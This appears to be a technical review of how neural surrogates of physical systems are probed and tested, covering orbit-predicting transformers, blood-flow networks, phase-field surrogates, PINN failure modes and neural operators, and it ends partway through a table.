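Removing this feature raised the global two-day error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of forecast skill, by 19%. Removing another feature with a fixed pattern and similar coverage had almost no effect. This is evidence against the explanation that removing any constantly active feature raises the error by giving later layers unfamiliar input, although the two features may differ in strength. Replacing the first feature with its average value instead of zero would be a cleaner test.

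The feature's role is still unknown. Only some mesh points in GraphCast have long-range connections, so the network may need to encode which ones do. Gu and Last suggest that such features might carry local signals across the globe, but in a first test, removing one of them hardly changed the effect of amplifying the spin feature. A search of the hidden layers for only textbook physics quantities would have missed this feature.

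## Planetary orbits: three studies and their conflicting verdicts

A planet orbiting a star is one of the simplest systems with a known law. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's, r the distance between them and G a constant. Kepler had earlier described the orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, without a formula for the force. A network that predicts orbits well could therefore be computing forces, as in Newton's law, or just continuing a curve, as Kepler's description allows.

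Three teams have examined transformers trained on simulated orbits. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. One team found no sign of Newton's law, a second found that forces appear when the network receives only the last two positions, and a third found that the original network already contained the force.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, leaving out the weak pull of the planets on each other. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. Each bin was a token, an item in a fixed vocabulary, like a word in a language model. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

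Its predicted orbits were very accurate. Their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network for a new task by training it further on a small dataset. The task was to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, and the dataset contained the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. The network predicted both the size and direction of the force poorly at the other points.

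In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. Two of the formulas were F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

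### The inductive bias probe

The force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that follows. Vafa and colleagues call these quantities the state, and they reason that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from the state. The test has five steps:

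1. Take one point from each of 100 orbits and label it with a simple function of the state, a randomly weighted sum of its components.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 labels.
3. Repeat with new points and new weights until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same 2,000 new inputs, and measure how far apart the predictions for each pair of inputs are, on average over the copies.
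5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the sequence of positions.

For two inputs x and x′, the measure in step 4 is

I(x, x′) = −mean of [m(x) − m(x′)]²

where m is a fine-tuned copy and the mean runs over all 100 of them. Suppose two planets have the same masses, position and velocity, but the network has seen 10 past positions of one and 500 of the other. The oracle gives both the same value every time, so I = 0. If the copies keep giving them different values, the network is generalising from something other than the state.

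The oracle is needed because 100 labels don't determine a single right answer for new inputs. It shows how similar two predictions should be if the learner works from the state. The similarities between the orbit network's predictions were far from the oracle's. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues preferred this indirect method to a linear probe because a probe may be able to read many quantities from the same hidden layer without showing which of them the network uses. In a circular orbit, for example, v² = G·m₂/r, so the force equals m₁·v⁴/(G·m₂), and a probe that seems to find the force may have found a function of the speed.

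They also object that a probe's result depends on how the tester describes the state. For the board game Othello, probes gave different results when the pieces were labelled black and white than when they were labelled as the current player's and the opponent's. The simplest inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it tests only whether two inputs share the same state. The version for orbits is still affected because its labels are weighted sums of positions, velocities and masses. A network that represented the same state by the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it might generalise smoothly in those terms and still score badly.

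The Othello results also show that a model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. A transformer pretrained on Othello games did no better on the probe's two measures than one without pretraining. It scored 0.70 against 0.71 for treating equal boards alike, and 0.62 against 0.84 for telling different boards apart. Yet when both learned to predict which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

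### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues conclude from the five formulas that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same fine-tuned network's predictions on the same test set. A network is a single function, so if its predictions followed a simple formula, the search should have found roughly the same one each time.

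The formulas suggest that the search found no law. The planets weigh at most 0.001 solar masses, so 2.19·m₁ is almost zero and cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) is 0.54 for every planet. In sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), the term 1/m₁ lies between a thousand and ten million, so a tiny change in mass turns the sine through many cycles and the result is close to random noise.

The task was also harder than it looks because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which can't be worked out from its orbit, since a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test system in the training data. But to use them, the network had to memorise a separate mass for each of about a thousand systems, while the oracle received the masses directly.

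The wide range of forces caused a further difficulty. Planet masses in the data span a factor of 10,000, star masses a factor of 10 and squared distances a factor of about 20,000, so the largest force can be two billion times the smallest. The fine-tuning minimised the squared error, which depends almost entirely on a few heavy planets close to their stars. This did not affect the oracle, which averaged the forces of the two labelled points with the most similar states.

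Neither difficulty explains the whole failure. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the strongest on each orbit was 1. This removes the planet's mass, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies then move visibly around their common centre, and their mass ratio can be inferred from their distances to it. The search returned F ∝ m₁·e^(−r), which correctly grows with one mass and falls with distance but is still the wrong law.

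### Seven thousand unrelated positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame the way the transformer received its data. Each token stands for a position bin and starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so the tokens for neighbouring bins are at first no more related than those for distant bins. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues tested how well it had done so, using the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with R² of about 0.86. Since the bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't work out distances, let alone forces.

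This argument goes too far, because the same network predicts the next position with an error vastly smaller than 11 AU. Its later layers must contain accurate positions even if the token vectors don't lie along a straight line. The probe also gives every token equal weight, including those for positions near the edge of the range, which few planets reach.

Cutting space into bins hides the force more directly. Half the sequences record positions once a week. In a week, the Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path by 0.0145 AU, about the width of one bin. At Jupiter's distance the bend is a twenty-seventh of a bin, so three successive positions give almost no information about the force. To predict such an orbit from binned data, a network has to combine many past positions, which favours fitting a curve.

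Liu and colleagues made three changes, which they tested on a simpler dataset with one planet, one time step and a star of fixed mass. The first was to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Fewer bins would also help. In tests on simple sine waves, the map's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

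With ordinary numbers, small errors built up during a rollout until planets fell into the sun or flew away. The second change therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network became less sensitive to its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best network with bins at every training set size.

### Ellipses or forces

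These two changes made the predictions more accurate, but the network still did not represent forces precisely. The third change limited how many past positions the network received. Under Newton's law, predicting motion requires only the current position and velocity, which the last two positions roughly determine. Liu and colleagues compared a transformer that received 2 positions with one that received 100. The table gives the probe's R² in the best layer.

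| Quantity | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force: size and components | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse: long and short axes, direction and elongation | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian network, which computes forces, and that a long context produces a Keplerian one, which fits an ellipse to past positions and continues it.

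The scores support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because each set of quantities can be calculated from the other. With G·m₂ = 1, a planet's distance r and speed v give the ellipse's half-length a through 1/a = 2/r − v². At r = 1 and v = 1.1, for example, a is 1.27, and the force per unit mass, 1/r², is 1. Any network that predicts the next position well has enough information to calculate both. The probe shows which quantities the hidden layers encode in a nearly linear form, and even the lower scores of 0.9 are high.

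Accurate prediction may also produce part of the high force score automatically. For small time steps Δt,

force per unit mass ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that has received two positions and is about to output the next one holds all three, so a linear probe could compute the force from them even if the network never did. This calculation is accurate to 0.3% on a circular orbit of radius 1 with Liu and colleagues' step of 0.2. It fails on the most elongated orbits, where the planet swings around the sun within a single step, so it can't account for the whole score. Scores for an untrained network would show how much the probe gets from the inputs alone, as they did for the equation solvers.

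The Newtonian network was less accurate over long rollouts than the network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. If each coordinate has an error of 0.1, a velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.7, which is 70% of the speed of a planet at radius 1. An engineer who selected a surrogate by its prediction error would therefore have chosen the ellipse-fitting network.

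Whether ellipse-fitting counts as a failure depends on what the network is for. The lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes it as a strategy that "does not reflect the true physical mechanism". But Ziming Liu's commentary, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that several models of the world can be equally good when the only task is to predict planets. For a single planet around a heavy star, the ellipse is an exact solution of Newton's equations. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where fitting an ellipse no longer works.

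### Reading the force from the frozen network

In the remaining study, also from 2026, researchers dispute that the force was ever missing. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size but kept the pretrained weights frozen. They fitted a linear probe to predict the force from the activations of the transformer's tenth block, out of twelve, and tested the probe on 50 sets of new orbits. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, as Vafa and colleagues had done.

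| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear probe, frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

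The frozen-probe team concludes that fine-tuning erased what the network had learned. Fine-tuning changed the early blocks' weights by less than 2% and the later blocks' weights by about 10%. The later blocks' activations no longer resembled the originals. Among the units that changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of −0.9 with the true forces, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

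These results show that a fine-tuned network can fail at a task even though the original network contained relevant information, which is a serious objection to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. But "erased" is too strong a word. A drop of 0.15 in the best correlation leaves much of the information in place, and the score of 0.05 measures the fine-tuned network's predictions, not what a probe could still read from its hidden layers.

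The row for the last layer is hard to reconcile with erasure. Fine-tuning only that layer leaves the tenth block untouched, yet the correlation was 0.65 instead of 0.91. The training data are a likely explanation for this part of the gap, since the linear probe learned from 10,000 simulated systems, whereas every star in the fine-tuning data had a mass of 1. The fine-tuning may also have taken larger steps than usual and so changed the network more. The study lists a learning rate of 0.001, while Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and found 0.0002 best.

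The team also warns against nonlinear probes, which they class with fine-tuning as invasive methods that can distort the result. But a nonlinear probe doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't erase anything the network learned. On orbits it did about as well as the linear probe, with slightly lower correlation and slightly smaller percentage error. These scores give no sign that the probe computed the quantity itself, which is the usual concern with flexible probes.

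### How much of the force is direction?

A rule much simpler than Newton's law, with no inverse-square term, can reach a correlation of 0.91. The true force always points at the star, so consider a rule that always predicts a force of constant size in that direction. When forces are scaled so that the strongest on each orbit is 1, as in Vafa and colleagues' solar-system test, this rule has a correlation of about 0.96 with the true force on an orbit with eccentricity 0.2, a typical elongation in these data.

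The probe on raw positions is a poor control for this. Its score of 0.45 shows that the force isn't a linear function of position, which is clear from the formula. Even the direction to the star, −x/r and −y/r, is nonlinear in x and y. Better controls would be a probe given this direction and a linear probe on an untrained transformer.

The formula search on the frozen probe's predictions doesn't settle the question either. The best of its seven candidates was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. The frozen-probe team treats the sine term as leftover noise around the recovered law, but at r = 10 the first term is only 0.001, while a sine can be as large as 1. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. The sine term depends on the star's mass, but none of the listed candidates contains the planet's mass, to which the force is proportional.

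The probe also did worse on some real planets. Its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its percentage error was about 70% for Uranus, although the correlation there stayed near 0.8.

### Gas flows and a hidden failure

The frozen-probe team also tested networks that predict the next step of three simulated gas flows. The target was the total internal energy, the heat energy of all the gas.

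One system is a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation. The best network had a prediction error of about 0.19, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.83 with the energy E and an average error of 36.9%. A formula search on that output gave E ≈ 1.48·P, where P is the pressure, which is close to the true relation for this gas, E = 1.5·P.

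But pressure is one of the network's inputs, so adding up the input pressures and multiplying by 1.5 gives the current energy exactly. The target is the energy one step later, which should differ only slightly, so an error of 36.9% is large. The result shows that the hidden layer preserves some information about the total pressure, which is much less than discovering an energy law.

The study includes a baseline that fits a linear regression to all the raw input values, but this baseline can't be expected to find the simple sum. A snapshot of the cooling layer has about 65,000 values, and the nine runs reserved for fitting the probe contain only about 900 snapshots. With more weights than examples, countless combinations of weights fit the data, and nothing in the regression favors equal weights for all pressures.

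The problem is worse for the outer layers of a red supergiant star, where each snapshot has at least 1.3 million input values and three runs were used for fitting. The raw-input baseline reached a correlation of 0.25, and the probe reached 0.91. The team takes this as proof that the network had formed a high-level abstraction. A fair baseline would be a regression on a single number, the average pressure.

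For the star, the search returned E ≈ 1.45·P + 0.42·ρ·v², where ρ is the density and v the speed of rising or sinking gas. The team interprets the second term as a kinetic energy correction because it has the right units. But internal energy doesn't include kinetic energy, so the term more likely reflects a correlation between internal and kinetic energy in this star.

The third system, a supernova, gives the best evidence against fine-tuning as a test. None of the networks predicted the explosion well, with errors between 0.30 and 0.37. The probe on the frozen network also failed, with a correlation of 0.21 and an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and reduced the error to 18%. A tester who saw only the fine-tuned results would conclude that the network had learned the energy from predicting the flow, but it had probably learned it during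 fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can therefore make a network look worse than it was, as may have happened with the orbits, or better, as happened with the supernova. In both cases, it would help to compare the network with an untrained one fine-tuned on the same labels, because only the difference between the two can come from pretraining.

### Three measurements that can all be right

The three studies measure different things. Vafa and colleagues measure what the network learns next from a few examples, which depends on the labels and the fine-tuning procedure as well as the pretrained weights. Liu and colleagues measure which quantities are linearly readable in new networks trained on simpler data. The frozen-probe team measures which are linearly readable in a network like the original.

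All the results are consistent with a transformer that predicts orbits by combining many past positions. It needs an accurate position and some measure of the orbit's shape, so a probe can recover the force approximately. Predicting orbits never requires it to output a force, so training it on a few force labels may produce a rule that fits those labels but fails elsewhere.

The two probing studies also produced similar numbers. The frozen probe's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. Liu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 for the force in the network they call Keplerian and 0.999 in the one they call Newtonian. By their standard, the original network is closer to the Keplerian one, though this comparison is only rough because the datasets differ.

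Even a high probe score wouldn't prove that a network applies Newton's law. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a deliberately faulty model of a cart that balances a pole. The model's hidden state was the true state, but they added noise to the rule that advances this state in time. Probes still recovered the state perfectly (R² = 1), but control of the cart got worse. To catch such faults, they compare the hidden state a model predicts several steps ahead with the one it computes from the actual observations at that step.

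### An experiment that would separate Kepler from Newton

A simple test needs no access to the hidden layers. Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and a short push raises its speed to 1.1. By Newton's laws, it then follows an ellipse that reaches a distance of 1.53. The tester gives the network 98 positions from the circle and two from the new path. A network that uses only the current position and velocity should predict the ellipse, whereas one that fits a curve to all the positions should stay close to the circle.

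The test is informative only for networks with a long context. A network that receives only two positions can't be influenced by the old circle, so it passes by design. Histories with a push are also unlike the training data, so a network might predict an orbit that fits neither explanation.

To find out whether the network uses the force that a probe reads, the tester has to edit it. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) provides a suitable method, developed for a transformer that predicts systems with an adjustable parameter. The experiment copies part of the activations from a run with one parameter value, the donor, into a run with another, the recipient, while the past states stay the same. The score is

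R = 1 − mean (edited − donor)² / mean (recipient − donor)²

where each term stands for a prediction. R = 1 means that the edit carried over the parameter's whole effect, and R = 0 that it brought the prediction no closer to the donor's. The controls are a sham edit, which puts back the recipient's own activations, and a random change of the same size.

For orbits, the parameter could be the star's mass. The tester prepares two histories, one for a star of one solar mass and one for a star of two, with positions recorded every six months. Both histories end with the same two positions, 5.2 AU from the star. Doubling the star's mass should move the next position about 0.37 AU, or 26 bins, towards the star. The tester copies only the part of the activations from which the probe decodes the force from one run into the other. If the prediction moves by that amount and the controls have no such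 effect, the network uses the force. If the prediction moves only when the tester copies the ellipse's parameters, the network predicts from the ellipse, as Kepler did.

The edit has to be made early in the network. Near the output, the force is almost a weighted sum of the next position and the two before it, so changing the probe's reading there would shift the prediction regardless of what the network had computed.

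A complementary test is to remove the force directions and check whether the predicted orbits get worse. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses a good control for this kind of test, which is to remove an equal number of random directions.

Testing whether fine-tuning erased the force information requires a separate experiment, in which the linear probe and the fine-tuned network learn from the same force labels. The tester then fits a new probe to the fine-tuned network's hidden layers. If this probe still reaches a correlation of about 0.9, fine-tuning preserved the information but the network did not use it.

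## Shortcuts that passed the usual tests

A network that predicts a planet's path by extending an ellipse is correct for a lone planet, so its shortcut does no harm until something disturbs the orbit. Other surrogates learned shortcuts that made their predictions wrong, but still passed because the usual test measured something else. In one study of blood flow, the inputs did not contain enough information to determine the right answer.

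### One vessel, two possible flows

Several research groups train networks to predict how blood moves through an artery from the shape of the artery. Cieślak and Czyżewski asked whether the shape determines the flow. For smooth flow in a long, gently curved tube, the velocity is approximately

u = [Q / πR²] · f(r/R) · T

where Q is the volume of blood passing per second, R is the local radius and T is a vector of length 1 pointing along the vessel. The function f describes how the speed falls from the centre (r = 0) to the wall (r = R). For steady flow, it is 2(1 − r²/R²).

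A scan of the vessel gives the radius R and the line along which T points, but not the flow rate Q. Suppose 100 cubic centimetres of blood per second pass through an aorta, the body's main artery, with a radius of 1.25 cm. The average speed is then about 20 cm/s. If Q doubles, all speeds double and the directions stay the same. If the blood runs backwards, Q is −100 and every velocity reverses. A network that receives only the shape must give the same answer in all three cases, because its input is the same. Adding the speed at every point to the inputs doesn't determine the sign of Q, because the velocities u and −u have the same speed.

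This sets a minimum error for any architecture or training method. Suppose that, among flows with identical inputs, a fraction p run forwards with velocity u and the rest run backwards with velocity −u. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is their average, (2p − 1)·u, which is zero when p = ½. The remaining error is 4p(1 − p)·|u|².

### Four sets of inputs

Cieślak and Czyżewski tested this on 46 aortas from a public collection, with velocities from a conventional flow solver. They used 37 for training, 4 for tuning and 5 for testing. They also trained new networks on 34 pulsating flows in straight tubes, for which an exact formula gives the velocity.

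Every version of their graph network received ten numbers at each mesh point, and only four of them differed between versions. Three of those four gave either the true direction of flow or the long axis of the vessel, and the fourth gave either the true speed or the local radius. The table shows the average angle between predicted and true velocity on the aortas, and the share of vectors that pointed backwards among the fastest fifth of the mesh points.

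| True values among the inputs | Angle error, aortas | Reversed, aortas | Reversed, straight tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shape only) | 45.7° | 16% | 33% |
| Speed | 62.0° | 24% | 24% |
| Direction | 3.2° | 0% | 0% |
| Direction and speed | 3.9° | 0% | 0% |

The 3.2° is a best case that a usable surrogate could not reach, because this network received the true direction and only had to copy it. The informative results are that a simpler graph network failed in the same way and that a better estimate of the vessel's direction at each point did not help.

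On the straight tubes, the missing sign explains the failure well. Each flow came from a random moment in the cycle, so forward and backward flow were about equally likely. The networks tended to get the flow direction either right or wrong throughout a tube. With only six test tubes, a reversal rate of a third is compatible with guessing.

The missing sign explains less on the aortas. The networks predicted velocity averaged over time there, and on average blood flows away from the heart. A network could therefore have inferred the sign by identifying which end of the aorta joins the heart, so the minimum error from the formula is close to zero. The networks also seem to have reversed parts of vessels rather than whole ones. If they had reversed whole vessels, the share of reversed vectors would have had a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points between test runs, but it was only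 12.

Reversals don't account for the whole angle error either. Even if every reversed vector was off by the full 180°, the others must have been off by 20° on average to give 45.7°. The model had 37 aortas to learn from, so ordinary learning errors probably caused much of this remaining error. Training must also be why the true speed made the directions worse, since extra information can't worsen the best possible prediction. The speed replaced the local radius in the inputs, which may have contributed.

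Cieślak and Czyżewski suspect that some published surrogates predict directions accurately by doing little more than reading the vessel's direction from the mesh. They have tested only networks they trained themselves, so this remains a prediction.

### Reversed blood still conserves mass

The networks for the aortas passed a check of mass conservation. The network whose inputs included direction and speed had an average normalised divergence of 0.0027, compared with 0.0021 in the solver's own data. The network that received only the shape had a divergence of 0.0035, even though it reversed about a sixth of the fastest vectors. Reversing a whole flow only changes the sign of its divergence, so zero divergence stays zero and the check can't detect that the flow runs the wrong way.

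The networks failed the same check on the straight tubes. The exact flows had a divergence of about 0.0001, and the predicted flows had about 0.1. Cieślak and Czyżewski call this a hundredfold violation, though their rounded figures imply something closer to a thousandfold. They conclude that the aorta networks had learned low divergence as a pattern in the training data rather than as a physical law.

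The tube results are weak evidence for that explanation. The networks that failed had trained on tube flows, which conserve mass almost exactly, so they could have learned the same pattern. They probably failed because they were less accurate. Even with the true direction among the inputs, their median angle error was 14°, compared with 3° on the aortas, and uneven errors create divergence. The result does show that passing on one kind of flow doesn't guarantee passing on another.

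A single summary number can be even more misleading. On a third dataset, of bent tubes, the network given only the shape predicted the pressure drop along the tube better than the network given direction and speed. Yet its angle error was eleven times as large, and its wall friction error was four times as large.

A tester should therefore check whether the inputs determine the correct answer before examining what the network learned. The tester can do this without training a network, by looking for two physical situations with identical inputs but different correct answers. If such a pair exists, the surrogate needs another input, such as the inflow over time or the moment in the heartbeat, because an extra physics term in the loss can't supply the missing information. Cieślak and Czyżewski repeated the analysis for a substance that drifts and diffuses along a line. Without information about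 which end had the higher concentration, even the best possible predictor got the orientation wrong half the time.

They also recommend that papers list every input and state whether it comes from the shape or the flow. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a model could get a good score from the stated inputs.

### Which droplets survive

In a mixture of two liquids that separate, droplets below a critical size dissolve into their surroundings, while larger ones survive. The Cahn–Hilliard equation describes this process and conserves the total amount of each liquid. *Bifurcation Preservation as a Physics Diagnostic for Neural Phase-Field Surrogates* (Salinas, Gonzalez-Mitjans and Liu, ICML 2026) checks whether a Fourier neural operator reproduces the correct critical size.

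The operator's relative rollout error on new droplets was a moderate 0.153, but the operator shifted the critical radius by 16.2%. A critical radius of 10, for example, would become 8.4 or 11.6. If the test droplets' radii were spread evenly from 5 to 25, only about 8% of the droplets would have the wrong outcome, so the average error could stay fairly low. But an engineer who used the surrogate to find the critical radius would get a wrong answer every time.

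Exact mass conservation did not correct the shift, which makes sense because the total mass is the same whether the liquid sits in the droplet or has spread through the surroundings. Different random starts, longer training and a convolutional network did not remove the shift either.

Salinas and colleagues then investigated why this boundary is hard to learn. They trained networks on the Allen–Cahn equation, a related model that does not conserve mass, and saved copies at intervals during training. The boundary was right in 13 of 24 copies. When they changed the equation to conserve mass, the number fell to 4. Conserving mass therefore seems to make the boundary harder to learn, although copies from the same training run are not independent evidence.

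Accuracy also mattered. Fully trained Allen–Cahn networks got the boundary between starting sizes at which droplets survive and those at which they vanish right, but networks whose training was stopped at the Cahn–Hilliard operator's error level did not. A more accurate Cahn–Hilliard surrogate might therefore get the boundary right too. The tester should check it directly by running the surrogate and the solver from a series of starting sizes and comparing which droplets survive.

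A surrogate can also produce good statistics when two of its errors cancel. *Learning noisy phase transition dynamics from stochastic partial differential equations* (2026) describes surrogates for a Cahn–Hilliard equation with random noise. The flow of material between neighbouring cells is roughly the mobility (how easily material moves) times a driving force, so a network that learns half the true force and twice the true mobility still gets the flow right. Versions that did not derive the force from a learned free energy reproduced the growth of the separated regions reasonably well, but their mobility was physically inconsistent. Comparing the learned mobility with the known one revealed the error.

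### Small residuals, wrong solutions

Because a PINN trains on the residual of its equation, it is natural to judge the result by the residual too. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed how badly this can go on a very simple problem:

u_t + β·u_x = 0,  u(x, 0) = sin x

The exact solution is the travelling wave sin(x − βt). For β above 10, the PINN's error reached almost 100%. The same network learned the solution when training started with a small β and gradually increased it, so the network was able to represent the solution. Krishnapriyan and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to the optimisation, which the equation's term in the loss makes harder.

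Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, give a different diagnosis. They trained a PINN with β = 50 on a grid of 400 points, and it returned zero almost everywhere. Zero satisfies the equation but not the starting condition. The network's output has to change from the sine wave to zero somewhere, and the residual is large there. But the residual was small at the training points, so the training loss was low. The residual at 10,000 new random points revealed the failure.

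The grid was too coarse to prevent this. If its 400 points form 20 rows in time, the wave travels 2.6 units between rows, about 40% of its wavelength. Between rows, the network's output can take almost any value without affecting the loss.

A rival explanation from 2025 is that ordinary single-precision arithmetic stops the optimisation too early and that double precision solves the problem. Andersen and Matsubara tested this on a wave equation where double precision had worked with 10,201 training points, and found that it failed with 144. When they also penalised steep changes in the residual, the network succeeded with 144 points. On the moving sine wave, the same method reduced the error to about 0.0005% with 800 points, compared with 0.7% for the best earlier method, which used 13 times as many points.

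Not every bad PINN has this problem. On the Allen–Cahn equation, the losses at training points and fresh points stayed high together, and double precision did help. A tester can therefore compare the two losses to find out which problem a PINN has. If only the training loss is low, the network needs more training points or a smoother residual. If both are high, the optimisation has not finished.

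Even a small residual at fresh points does not guarantee a correct solution. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, studied equations split into two parts. For example, a steady temperature u with heat source f obeys

−∇·q = f,  q = ∇u

One PINN computed q by differentiating u, so the second equation held exactly. Another returned u and q separately, with only a weak penalty for violating that equation. The usual residual measures the first equation, which contains q but not u. This second PINN could therefore return u = 0 everywhere and still have a residual of zero.

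In 53 of 64 such pairs, the twin had the lower residual at fresh points but violated the relation between its outputs, while the other network passed all checks. Choosing by residual would have selected the wrong network each time. In a second experiment with six kinds of network, the same happened in 46 of 48 pairs. The penalty weight of 0.001 made violations likely, so these rates are weak evidence about PINNs with a stronger penalty. Musah recommends checking the boundary values and the relations between outputs first, then comparing residuals only among networks that pass.

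*Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) reports another case in which the temperature field was clearly wrong even though the residual was near zero, and calls this "residual hallucination". It probably happened because the network failed to reproduce the curvature of the temperature. In a heat equation without sources, a field with almost no curvature can have a small residual even if its temperatures are wrong.

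The residual also can't reveal that the engineer typed in the wrong equation. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), PINNs trained with wrong coefficients had losses as low as those with the right ones, or lower, but gave wrong solutions. The remedy is to recompute the residual of the finished network for a range of coefficients. Suppose the engineer wanted β = 50 but trained with β = 40. The network returns sin(x − 40t), and its mean squared residual for any other β is

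(β − 40)² / 2

The minimum lies at 40, which reveals the mistake. This worked on all three equations tested and needs no retraining, but the tester must know the correct value.

Musah found an error that no check on a single run detected. An extra term in the loss pulled a simulated flow towards vortices at four chosen places. A designer might add such a term to encourage an expected pattern. The vortices appeared, and the network passed the checks. Musah then deleted the force that drives the fluid and trained the network again. Nearly all of the vortices remained, so they came from the extra term, not the physics.

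### The same flow on a finer grid

A Fourier neural operator accepts any grid, so an engineer could train it on coarse simulations, which take less compute, and use it on fine ones. This can fail, and the engineer cannot detect the failure from the error on the training grid. Sakarvadia and colleagues separated two changes that normally occur together when the grid gets finer: the same waves are sampled at more points, and shorter waves appear that the coarse grid could not represent.

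To test the effect of changing the grid alone, the researchers filtered the data so that every grid contained the same long waves. The operators still made larger errors on new grids, and their predictions contained short waves absent from both the training data and the test input. The error also rose when the researchers kept the grid fixed and added shorter waves to the data.

Aliasing can explain why the grid matters even if the waves stay the same. For instance, when a layer squares 6 waves, a false 4-wave pattern appears on 16 cells but not on 32. A network that had learned to use or correct this pattern would make errors on the finer grid.

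When both changes occurred together, the test loss varied between grids by a factor of about 10 for the Navier–Stokes equations and 2 for Burgers' equation. For Darcy flow, which describes water seeping through porous ground, the factor was about 1, yet the predictions on the finest grid had visible stripes. The stripes showed up clearly in the energy spectrum, which gives the strength of each wavelength, so testers should compare spectra as well as average errors.

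Training on several grids solved the problem, even when 70% of the examples came from the coarsest one. Two other remedies had been proposed, but adding the equation's residual to the loss made the operators less accurate, and increasing its weight made them worse. Networks restricted to long waves avoided the false patterns but could not predict short waves.

Duruisseaux and colleagues had blamed many such failures on poor settings. Sakarvadia and colleagues searched systematically for good settings, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, settings chosen for one grid may not be the best for another.

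There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) proves that success on finer grids is not guaranteed in general, even for simple operators and very flexible networks. Coarse data leave open what happens between the grid points, much as the shape of an aorta leaves the inflow open. Success becomes possible under a smoothness condition called Hölder regularity:

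|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^α

This limits how much a function can vary between neighbouring points. With C = 1, α = 1 and points 0.1 apart, the function's value anywhere between them is within 0.05 of its value at the nearest point. Smoothness may therefore explain why some teams report success on finer grids and others report failure.

### Foundation models under 25 conditions

Physics foundation models are large networks trained on many kinds of simulation, in the hope that they will work on new ones. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five model designs on eight equations. For each equation, it combined five levels of complexity in the starting field with five sizes of time step between frames, giving 25 test conditions. Training covered only three of these: simple fields with small steps, medium fields with medium steps, and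 complex fields with large steps.

The table shows results for training data divided evenly among those three conditions. The last column gives the average ratio of each model's error on an equation to its error under the training conditions.

| Test conditions | Average relative error | Average ratio to training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.225 | 1.00 |
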